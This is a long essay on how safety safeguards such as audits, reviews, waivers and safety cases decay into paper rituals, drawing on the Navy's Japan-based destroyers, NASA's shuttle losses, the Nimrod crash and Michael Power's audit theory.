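# How Safety Checks Turn into Rituals, and What Keeps Them Working

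## What it means for a safeguard to become a ritual

A safeguard is a recurring activity, such as an audit, an emergency exercise, a review or a checklist, meant to find or stop a hazard before it does harm. Ritual compliance means carrying out a safeguard's visible steps, such as holding the meeting, ticking the boxes and filing the report, when those steps no longer find or stop the hazards they are there for. Some safeguards continue this way for a long time.

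The US Navy's surface fleet in Japan is a well-documented case of a safeguard becoming a ritual. The crew of a US warship should hold current certifications in areas such as navigation, seamanship and damage control. A destroyer in San Diego earns them during a 36-month cycle of maintenance and training and goes overseas only once it is fully qualified. Ships in Japan count as permanently deployed, and their crews had to renew certifications on a rolling 24-month schedule. When one lapsed, the local squadron, the fleet's trainers and commanders in the United States could review the gap and keep the ship on patrol under a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan, a kind of waiver, or formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017) describes how this stopgap became normal practice over about two years.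 The GAO (Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress) found that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share in May 2015. That summer two of the destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, had collisions that killed 17 sailors.

Nobody can draw a straight line from the lapsed certifications to the collisions. What the Navy did next is more telling. In October 2017 it cancelled every one of the waivers, and fleet commanders assessed the manning, training and equipment of the ships in Japan. Fifteen of the 18 passed, according to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019), a progress report on the reforms, and commanders sidelined the other three at once. One ship in six, then, was not ready by the Navy's own criteria, and it took a new check to hold those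 ships in port. (Assessors working just after two fatal accidents had every reason to be strict, so some of those refusals may reflect the moment as much as the ships.)

Before the reforms, a Navy ship with a lapsed certification could still have a risk assessment, a mitigation plan and an approval. These are records, meaning the signatures, scores, logs or reports that a safeguard leaves behind. The check itself is somebody looking at the work who can notice that it is wrong and do something about it. Records and checks usually occur together, so people treat one as evidence of the other, but a record can easily exist without an effective check. The same gap appeared during the reforms. In November 2017 the surface force issued a policy on crew fatigue, and all ships reported that they complied with it, but anecdotal feedback suggested that practice was patchy whenever the work got heavy.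 The Navy also tested 164 watch officers without notice. Of these, 91% passed the written paper, but the same assessment found weaknesses in applying the rules that keep ships from hitting each other.

What counts as checking depends on the safeguard. An audit compares a sample of what people did with a standard for what they should have done, to find gaps, including those that insiders have stopped seeing. An emergency exercise tests for faults that never show up on ordinary days, such as a plan that relies on a phone line nobody answers any more. A review puts a proposed step in front of people who can refuse it. In *System Effects*, which draws on her work for the second shuttle accident inquiry, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the review NASA held before shuttle launches as formal, adversarial and open to all. Its purpose was to vet every engineering judgement of risk before flight.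 A checklist is meant only to catch an omitted step while there is still time to go back and do it. In each case someone can produce the record without doing the checking, as when an auditor reads the maintenance log but never looks at the machine.

### Drift, and why it alarms so few people

Practice usually becomes unsafe through drift, a gradual movement away from safe practice in steps that each seem reasonable. The best-known picture of drift comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) treats the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the firm goes broke, beyond another the workload is more than people will bear, and beyond the third the work stops being safe. Inside those edges people have a good deal of freedom, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling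 of molecules in a gas.

Management pushes work away from the economic edge by rewarding whatever is cheaper, and workers push it away from the workload edge by finding easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety edge, and an accident may follow if work crosses that edge irreversibly. Safety campaigns push back, but Rasmussen thought they help only while someone keeps them going.

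One of Rasmussen's examples of drift was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate choices about passenger numbers, truck loads, timetables and berths. Each was trying to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how the choices combined. Most of this would not have looked like misconduct. People almost never follow instructions to the letter, and Rasmussen observed that civil servants do so as a form of strike, so rule-breaking is not a very useful sign of drift either.

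This picture isn't based on measurements. Rasmussen inferred the migration from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and anyone would expect to find it in disasters. We can't tell from that sample how many organisations faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

Later literature calls the push from management production pressure, meaning the pull of schedule, cost, output or competition on people who also have safety duties. This pressure explains why practice changes, but it explains less well why intelligent people can watch the change and feel fine. Vaughan attributes this to the normalization of deviance, her term for coming to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable because nothing bad followed. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found the pattern again in the loss of Columbia. Engineers saw warning signs that were easy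 to accept. After a flight with damage, the next might have less damage or none, which looked like a successful fix. Some incidents were so strange that nobody expected a repeat, while others happened so often that the machine seemed to be behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was no threat.

A safeguard can become a ritual without anyone acting in bad faith. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the danger, weighs it against the benefit and goes ahead. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are vulnerable to the same process, and that a company could complete every model evaluation and every red-teaming exercise (a deliberate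 attempt to make a system misbehave) and still drift towards failure. They argue largely by analogy with three thoroughly investigated disasters, and they grant that these cases show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure.

### Safeguards are work too

Rasmussen's gradients act on safety reviewers as well as on the people who load ferries and fly shuttles. Reviewers have schedules, managers and thick files to read by a deadline, and like anyone else they will find an easier way to get through the reading.

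Rasmussen observed that designers of hazardous systems provide several layers of defence, so that if one fails, another holds. A breach in a single layer therefore has no immediate, visible effect, and the person responsible never gets the unpleasant surprise that would teach them to stop. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time".

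Requiring a record makes a safeguard more likely to become a ritual. Somebody will probably ask for a missing report, but if an inspector files the report and skips the inspection, in most weeks nothing happens. An inspector short of time will therefore drop the inspection and keep filing the report. This would explain why safeguards under pressure so often become rituals instead of disappearing. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar complaint, that audits had become "rituals of verification".

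Besides pressure, a check can become a ritual because the people it depends on have gradually come to accept the problems it should catch. Participants in NASA's launch review relied on engineering analysis from the project groups, which had already decided that the anomalies were safe to fly. So the review, in Vaughan's word, "ratified" the pattern of accepting them.

Success can slowly weaken a safeguard. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes a loop in which close oversight lowers the accident rate until people stop believing that accidents can happen. Oversight then seems harsh and expensive, so managers cut it back. Accidents do not rise immediately, which makes the cuts look sensible. Marais and Leveson also describe employees under process certification schemes who follow the letter of the documentation standards but ignore their intent, usually because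 the requirements interfere with their normal work and bring no visible reward. They present these as recurring patterns and illustrate them with cases, but do not estimate how common they are.

Demand for certified ships in the western Pacific exceeded what the Navy's base at Yokosuka, Japan, could supply, and the Navy cancelled 84 training events to meet it. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Post-Collision Review* (2017) quotes the Navy's internal review as finding that leaders had "marginalized the standard" by routinely using ships that fell short of it. Seamanship declined, and people "could no longer recognize" that the processes for identifying and assessing readiness had stopped working, according to another passage from the review quoted in Army Times' *Navy finds deep-rooted failures led to fatal collisions* (2017).

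### Fraud, repeal and checks that never worked

A useless check is not always a ritual, and the remedy depends on which kind of useless it is.

People who comply ritually mostly believe their own records, whereas fraud involves someone who knows the record is false and wants others to believe it. Vaughan reports that NASA personnel were convinced that, having followed all the rules, they had done everything possible for the safety of the mission. The distinction can blur, as when a technician ticks "inspected" without inspecting. The record is untrue, but whether it is fraud depends partly on whether anyone in the building still takes the tick to mean an inspection.

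An organisation may also drop a safeguard openly. The Navy's reforms cut 63 inspections and assist visits to give commanding officers back time for training and maintenance, and the Navy maintained that the programme was no less rigorous. The Navy may have been wrong, but critics could see what had been removed and argue for its return. A safeguard that has become a ritual, by contrast, stays on the schedule, and people at later stages continue to rely on it.

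Waivers are hard to classify because each is formal and signed, yet enough of them add up to a repeal that nobody decided on. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the space shuttle had over 3,000 waivers in force at any time, compared with just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories.

The safeguard hardest to tell apart from a ritual is one that never worked. Many financial firms send major changes to their computer systems to a change advisory board, a standing group that approves or rejects them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards had approved over 90% of the major changes under review in 2019, and that in some firms the board had rejected none, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The approval rate alone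 is weak evidence against the boards. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, so a board with perfect foresight would also have approved the great majority. The stronger evidence is that those incidents, about 2,600 of them, still happened, and a board that rejects nothing blocks none of them. Such a board may still improve a change by asking awkward questions before the vote, but a count of rejections wouldn't show it. The regulator's guess, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, was that the boards might be doing "flight control" more than assurance.

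There is reason to doubt that change approval boards ever caught more than they do now. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research programme on how companies deliver software, reports no evidence that a more formal, external approval process was associated with fewer failed changes. That finding describes a pattern across many organisations, so some individual boards may once have done some good. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* points out that change meetings and their paperwork date from a time of big, infrequent changes. According to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, the average firm in the regulator's sample made 35,000 changes of all sizes in 2019, or close to a hundred a day. A meeting that worked for a few large changes a month could stop working at that pace, even if its rules stayed the same. Unless somebody recorded what the boards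 caught in earlier years, an outsider can't tell whether they decayed or never worked. The difference matters because a decayed check may be worth repairing, while one that never worked is better scrapped.

An organisation needs a way to tell whether a check can still find faults. The Navy's second, independent review called for checks and balances that are themselves "continually evaluated", as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High-Level Readiness Review* quotes it. Records alone are not enough for such an evaluation, because the number of recorded problems can change even when the number of actual problems does not. Marais and Leveson report that when the US aviation regulator granted pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, they fell sixfold. Pilots' willingness to report had probably changed, rather than the distance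 between aircraft. An audit that finds nothing is similarly ambiguous, since the work may be clean or the auditor may have missed the faults. To tell which, an organisation needs the safeguard's detection rate, the share of existing faults it catches. Measuring that rate requires someone to know, independently of the check, how many faults there were to find.

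## How audits come to check records instead of work

Accident inquiries keep finding auditors who read the signatures on safety records but didn't check whether the safeguards still worked. They do this even though they come from outside, have time set aside for looking, and aren't expected to take a signature on trust. Michael Power gave the best-known explanation in a pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), and then in a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote mainly about Britain, where governments had spread auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Safety was not his main subject, but his argument applies to it with few changes.

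### Control of control

Power begins with people who depend on an organisation whose work they cannot observe. Taxpayers want to know that a hospital spends their money well, and passengers want to know that an airline maintains its engines. They no longer feel able to take the professionals' word for it, so they, or a government acting for them, ask an independent outsider to check.

The outsider then finds that the work is too big and specialised to inspect. A hospital may treat thousands of patients a week, and it can take a doctor an hour to judge whether one of them received the right treatment. Financial auditors had faced this problem long before. Once companies grew too large for anyone to check every transaction, auditors tested a sample and relied on the company's own internal controls for the rest, such as a rule that the clerk who orders goods may not also approve the payment.

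Power thought auditors had applied this solution in fields far from accounting. An auditor judges the organisation's system for controlling the work rather than the work itself. Power called this "control of control". In an aircraft hangar, for example, the auditor might ask whether a procedure exists for inspecting fuel pipes, whether mechanics have signed to confirm that they followed it, and whether a manager reviews the signatures. The hangar can pass all three checks even if a fuel pipe is leaking.

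Checking the controls is reasonable, because the hangar's own staff see the aircraft every day, and a good system for catching their mistakes will find far more leaks than a visitor could in a week. But the auditor's verdict now depends on the assumption that tidy controls mean safe work, which the audit does not test.

Finally, the organisation adapts to being audited. Much skilled work leaves no trace, so an auditor has nothing to read until somebody creates a record. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes organisations building control systems and reporting structures that outsiders can inspect and evaluate. Power thinks this preparation drives the growth of auditing. An auditor who visits afterwards finds the expected documents, and both sides can reasonably feel that the audit went well.

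The cycle also continues after an audit fails. Power observed in the 1990s that after a scandal people tend to blame the particular auditor and then ask for more auditing, which creates more controls to check. As with the ferry at Zeebrugge, this can happen even when everyone acts reasonably.

### Decoupling and colonization

An audited organisation may respond by decoupling what it formally reports from what it does. A compliance office keeps the auditors satisfied while everyone else carries on as before. The demands of the audit may instead reshape the work itself, which Power called colonization.

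The idea of decoupling comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt plans, departments and procedures that do little for their daily work because outsiders regard these as signs of a properly run organisation, and funding and legal standing depend on what outsiders think. Since the official procedures may also get in the way, people keep them separate from the work. Close inspection would expose this gap, so people have a reason to avoid it. Inspection then becomes ceremonial, and everyone assumes good faith.

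The US surface fleet's fatigue policy looks like a mild case of decoupling, since compliance was full on paper but patchy at sea. Captains had not necessarily lied, because a captain can adopt a watch schedule, report having adopted it, and then abandon it in a busy week.

Power's discussion of colonization draws on research by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland on how published rankings affected American law schools. People in the schools thought the rankings crude and damaging, but they paid more and more attention to the figures they sent in, including those on how many students found jobs. The rankings became more closely tied to how the schools were run. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the schools should have sent in the figures and carried on teaching as before.

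In a safety setting, colonization is probably harder to notice than decoupling. An inspector can expose a decoupled safeguard by visiting the shop floor and comparing the work with the records. In a colonized workplace the work matches the records, because people have arranged it to suit them, but they no longer pay attention to whatever the forms leave out. Behavioural studies that Power cites also suggest that heavy control can weaken people's own motives for doing a job well, so the work that the forms do cover might suffer too.

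In 2012, the organisation scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished the gap between policy and practice, which Meyer and Rowan had described, from a gap between means and ends. In a means-ends gap, people carry out the policy, but it has little to do with the goal. According to Power, they argue that this is becoming more common, especially where the goal is vague and nobody is sure what produces it, as with diversity or environmental sustainability. Safety against rare disasters has a similar problem, because in most years nothing happens whether the procedure is good or bad.

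The two gaps need different treatment. More monitoring may get mechanics to do an inspection they have been skipping, but if they are faithfully inspecting the wrong pipe, it makes them inspect that pipe more often.

### Why auditing survives its critics

By 2019 Power thought his earlier account was incomplete. It explained why organisations adopt audits of doubtful value, but not how auditing becomes established inside an office, or why it keeps growing when so many of the people who do it complain about it. His new answer centres on the audit trail, the chain of documents that lets an accountant trace a line in the annual accounts back to the original invoice.

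An audit trail starts when someone records an action as what Power calls a primary trace, such as a tick on a checklist, an answer on a questionnaire or an entry in a log. These traces have to be simple and standardised so that staff can combine them into an account of the whole organisation. Others may then reduce that account to a score and compare it with the scores of rivals.

With repetition, people come to take the account for granted as a fact about the organisation, a quality that Power, borrowing from philosophy, calls facticity. They also become inclined to produce more of these accounts. They know the form is crude, but they fill it in anyway and treat next quarter's score as news about the hospital. Critics get drawn in too, because they still have to submit the figures and have to study a ranking closely to dispute it. It is also hard to argue against an exercise whose stated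 purpose is transparency.

Power assembled this theory from other people's studies, which is not the same as testing it, but it helps show where a safety audit stops. An auditor can correctly follow the trail from the annual safety figure to the monthly summary and then to the signed inspection sheet without ever seeing the pipe. The trail ends at that sheet, so following it cannot show whether the sheet is true.

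Sometimes the record is the right place to look. Power mentions computer security, where unauthorised use leaves traces in a system's logs, so an auditor can look for intruders by reading them. Bookkeeping has the same advantage for some kinds of fraud. But a refinery's records don't automatically show corrosion or fatigue, so an auditor who applies the habits of bookkeeping there loses that advantage and may not notice.

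Even an auditor who does go and look may bring back only part of what they saw. In a study of hospitals' internal audits, Gelderen (2017) found that interviews and site visits let auditors pick up "soft signals", such as an unsafe culture or departments that worked badly together. Hospital boards regarded the audits as effective, but complained that the soft signals were missing from the written reports. The auditors had noticed the problem, and it dropped out when they turned their visit into a document. (The boards' good opinion is evidence that they found the audits useful for governing, which is a different matter from how many dangers the audits caught.)

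In his later article, Power is also less critical of auditing than he was in his books, and he denies that it is inherently harmful. An organisation can easily neglect something that it values in principle but never records, and a record makes that value visible and gives people something to act on. He would therefore weigh the familiar damage from auditing against these benefits. A safety manager may do better in a budget meeting with a crude count of near misses than with a general sense of unease.

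### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. Engineers had introduced the design flaws when they fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969 and when they modified the aircraft in about 1979 and 1989.

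The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. His Nimrod Review (2009) focused heavily on the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case was the best chance to find the aircraft's flaws. Work on it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

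BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the analysis. The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In principle, both the project team and QinetiQ would read BAE's work.

According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air duct, had both labels. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained. The project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.

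The auditors Power describes read the records instead of examining the work, but in this case the people responsible for checking did not read even the records. BAE had marked the hazards as open in its own reports, so reading them would have shown that the analysis was unfinished, without anyone inspecting the fuselage.

The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have identified the fire risks, that someone would have dealt with them, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. His first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the team knew about this hazard and accepted it. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, an incident that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

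Many engineers treated the exercise lightly because most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a matter of writing down a conclusion they had already reached, and the Review calls the result a "tickbox" exercise. Ritual compliance describes the project team and QinetiQ quite well. It describes BAE's conduct at the handover less well, because on Haddon-Cave's account its managers knew that the work was incomplete and chose not to mention how much remained. BAE could easily mislead the project team and QinetiQ because they were treating the safety case as a ritual.

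BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, while QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, but investigators had photographs and recording equipment, and accident agencies in Britain and the United States confirmed the main conclusions about the fire. Whatever caused the accident, the hazards had still been left open and the reports unread.

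Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, returned to the subject in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), in which he complained of "paper safety" across military safety cases in general. Military project teams routinely bought safety cases from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Some consultancies had their secretaries assemble the documents, and padded them to justify the invoice. The documents described old aircraft as designed and left out decades of wear. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base, RAF Kinloss, knew the Nimrod safety case existed, and none of the operators there had helped to write it. This is a fairly pure example of decoupling, because several years of safety analysis went on out of sight of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

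The format of a safety case can mislead its author. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that places the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. The main claim is usually that the system is safe. An author who starts there will look for evidence that supports it, and can complete the diagram without asking what might make the system dangerous. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives a "false comfort". He took up a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that the author should instead argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not.

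Audits of these safety cases might have caught the problem, but Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to examine the process of writing them rather than their substance. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had already told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He said they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started.

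Despite all this, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government's response included a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). That authority's manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls, but still calls the documents safety cases. It would take a separate measurement to find out whether people working from the manual find more hazards than their predecessors did.

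The nuclear industry seems to have struggled to follow the same advice. In November 2025, eight years after Haddon-Cave's speech, a government-backed review described the sector as preoccupied with paperwork at the expense of real safety, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*. The forum then gathered about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries and their regulators, who described requirements piling up without anyone removing the older ones, though none of them argued for less regulation.

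### What investigators blame audits for

Nimrod is a single, extreme case. *Weighing the Pig Never Made It Heavier* (2011), by Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe, looks more broadly at workplace safety auditing in Australia. Besides the unintended consequences of auditing, it lists five categories of failure: workers take no real part in the audit, people produce paperwork for the audit's sake, a good score displaces safety as the goal, auditors and managers are confused about the criteria, and some auditors lack independence or skill. Power's theory would predict the paperwork and the focus on scores, but the theory isn't needed to explain the last category, since an incompetent auditor would miss things even in an organisation that kept no records.

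In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined what investigators mean when they blame a disaster partly on poor auditing. They searched 44 reports on major accidents for claims about what an audit could have done but did not (counterfactual statements). From these they identified nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups.

In one group, auditors found a threat but misjudged how much it mattered. In another, they dealt inadequately with known problems that were getting worse. A further group involves confusion over the audit's purpose and scope. In the remaining group, which is the closest to Power's argument, auditors lacked focus on the critical hazards or attended to paperwork over operations. This group also includes what Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently", when auditors miss a threat while praising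 the organisation's performance.

An audit that fails silently may well be worse than no audit, because a glowing report gives a manager a reason to stop worrying, while a manager without one knows that nobody has looked. Haddon-Cave similarly thought that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they reassured people.

Much of this list has little to do with records, however. If an audit identifies a corroding pipe and the company doesn't repair it, the failure comes after the auditor has looked at the work and found the fault. Power's mechanism therefore explains only some audit failures, and sending every auditor out of the office and onto the plant would not prevent others.

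Hutchinson and colleagues studied accidents, so their cases could not include an audit that led someone to replace a pipe in time to prevent one. The investigators also knew that an accident had followed, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it did at the time. The 44 reports are good evidence of how investigators think audits go wrong, but not of what share of audits go wrong or how many accidents audits have prevented.

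### How far Power's evidence goes

Critics of *The Audit Society* have questioned whether it describes a single phenomenon. In 2000, the accounting scholars Christopher Humphrey and David Owen asked whether Power was describing auditing or the wider spread of performance measurement. Josephine Maltby rejected the label in the title of a 2008 essay, *There Is No Such Thing as the Audit Society*. Power has since conceded some of this, writing that the term refers "imprecisely" to a growth in new forms of accounting and performance measurement. This matters for safety because an inspector who opens up a gearbox and a consultant who scores a binder of records may both call their work an audit, and evidence that the consultant's method fails doesn't show that the inspector's does.

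The larger problem is that Power did not measure whether audits work. His evidence consists of institutional history, official documents and other people's case studies, much of it from the British public sector. He makes a good case that auditing spread and that organisations changed themselves to suit it. But he had neither the detection rates needed to show that audits miss most faults nor the comparison with similar unaudited organisations needed to show that audits do more harm than good. He would probably reply that this is part of his point, since nobody paying for the audits had that evidence either.

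That reply is a fair criticism of the people who ordered the audits, but it doesn't establish whether the audits were useless. Poor auditing isn't inevitable either, since field experiments have shown that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful.

Defenders of safety cases also object to how critics use Nimrod. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the work on recurring organisational patterns, wrote a paper criticising safety cases that discussed the accident at length. In comments published by the US Chemical Safety Board, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objected that she had given a notorious failure much more space than the researchers who took a different view. He thought that published data, such as figures from the North Sea oil industry, did not support one of her criticisms, but he acknowledged that she was not trying to prove safety cases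 useless. Wilkinson is right that one disaster is weak evidence about a whole method, particularly when the disaster is famous because the method failed. Offshore accident figures also have a weakness as evidence, because equipment, training and the type of work change along with the regulations.

Formal compliance can also be read more hopefully. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that outside monitoring makes it harder for an organisation to leave a policy unimplemented, so more organisations end up carrying theirs out. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the policy achieves anything. But even a requirement adopted for show can give someone inside the organisation something to cite. The Nimrod safety case listed the fire risk under a number and labelled the work unfinished, so anyone on the project team who had wanted to press the matter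 could have started from that entry.

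## How pressure and past success wear down reforms made after accidents

People with safety concerns are most likely to be heard after a fatal accident. Managers accept delays, funding becomes available, and an outside inquiry explains which safeguards failed. If safeguards created or repaired under these favourable conditions still decay, decay must be hard to avoid. The longest record of such reforms comes from NASA, the US space agency, which lost crews in 1967, 1986 and 2003 and reorganised its safety work each time.

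### From Challenger to Columbia

In 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that still advises NASA, and told the agency to set up separate safety offices. But those offices got their money from the programmes they oversaw, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

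This dependence continued after the next accident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 with seven people on board, and the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, attributed many of the failures to a lack of independent safety oversight. It recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July, and its staff soon began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and the lack of spare parts. But the head of the office never got direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still relied on programmes and field centres for their budgets. In 1990 the GAO judged that the new structure might have "appeared adequate" but that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. It called for central funding, which NASA had not introduced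 by the time it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Some of what looks like decay at NASA is reform that the agency never finished. A new office at headquarters is easy to announce, and any visitor can confirm that it exists. Moving the safety budget out of the programmes would have taken money and control away from programme managers, which may be why NASA never did it.

In the 1990s NASA weakened the half of the reforms that it had made. Its budget lost about 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the agency was also paying for the International Space Station. In 1996 it began handing the shuttle's operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over "oversight" of production, safety and cost, and NASA kept "insight", which meant following the work through reviews and metrics. Under this arrangement NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory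 government inspections. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management roles. This is close to what Power called control of control, because NASA had shifted some of its attention from the hardware to the contractor's figures.

The advisory panel reviewed the contract in November 1996, while NASA was still putting it into effect, and concluded that the streamlining had created no unacceptable risk. That may have been true at the time. Three years and several close calls later, an independent team reported that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, that the desire to cut costs was weakening its ability to manage risk, and that the safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA responded by forming another team, which recommended removing barriers to communication and hiring experts to help find them. In 2002 a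 task force supported by the RAND Corporation again found no truly independent safety body with the power to stop a launch. It proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" to every flight.

In each of these reviews after 1996, outsiders examined NASA and correctly identified the problem, as the GAO had done in 1990, so the reviews were not rituals. But nothing obliged NASA to act on their findings.

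Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Managers had been working to a tight timetable for the space station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a key section in February 2004.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any analysis to justify doing so, even when they had the tools for it. The board had expected a vigorous safety organisation, because NASA had told its members that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. Safety staff were also not deeply engaged in the launch reviews or the meetings that managed each mission, though the board had expected them to be. The Rogers Commission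 had called the system before Challenger "silent safety", and the board found the same silence 17 years later. The board thought that independent checks had slowly given way to processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". Waivers had also become routine, and more than a third of those covering the shuttle's most critical parts had gone ten years without a review.

While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of engineers studied the foam strike. They had the right expertise, but their charter was vague and they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. Managers turned down the team's request for photographs of the damaged wing. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required someone to show that it was safe.

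### Flying again

NASA grounded the shuttle for two and a half years and spent about $1.5 billion to get it ready to fly. It also chartered an outside task group to check its work against the 15 recommendations that the accident board wanted in place before the next launch. The group found that NASA had met the intent of all but three, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008). All three exceptions concerned the hazard that destroyed Columbia: foam coming off the tank, the shuttle's ability to survive a strike, and the crew's ability to inspect and repair the damage.

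Seven members of the task group thought the score was too flattering. In observations attached to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they described a programme that had immediately gone back to letting launch dates drive its work. On 11 February 2003, ten days after the accident, the next shuttle flight was scheduled for 3 April. It launched in July 2005, and until then the planned date was never more than a year away. Engineers told the group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how much time they had. For example, NASA decided against fitting a heater to a pipe on the fuel tank where ice could form, and chose a simpler "drip lip" that was quicker to install. Doubts about the lip continued, and NASA eventually had to roll the shuttle back from the launch pad and fit the heater.

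NASA relaxed its requirements as launch dates approached. It would declare an achievement mandatory before launch, find that it was difficult, and relabel it a goal. At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager said that "items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody at the table objected. In the files it submitted to show that it had carried out the recommendations, NASA relied more on volume than on accuracy. It submitted some early, apparently to find out what the group would require to pass them. When the group complained, it was told that the engineers who could supply the detail were busy "doing real work".

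The shuttle programme also continued to use past success as a reason to accept risk. The shuttle's requirements allowed no debris to come off the tank, yet Crippen and colleagues point to more than 15,000 recorded instances of damage to the orbiters, which managers had come to accept because no shuttle had been lost that way. After the Columbia accident, the programme accepted the risk of ice hitting a set of doors on the orbiter's underside and gave "flight history" as the reason.

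These seven people were writing outside their charter and had gone looking for signs of cultural problems, and they agreed that many of the improvements were real. But they wrote before the launch, without the benefit of hindsight. When the shuttle flew, a large piece of foam came off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the shuttles for another year.

### How success leads to cuts

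The space shuttle flew 87 successful missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) built a model in which that success helps cause the next accident.

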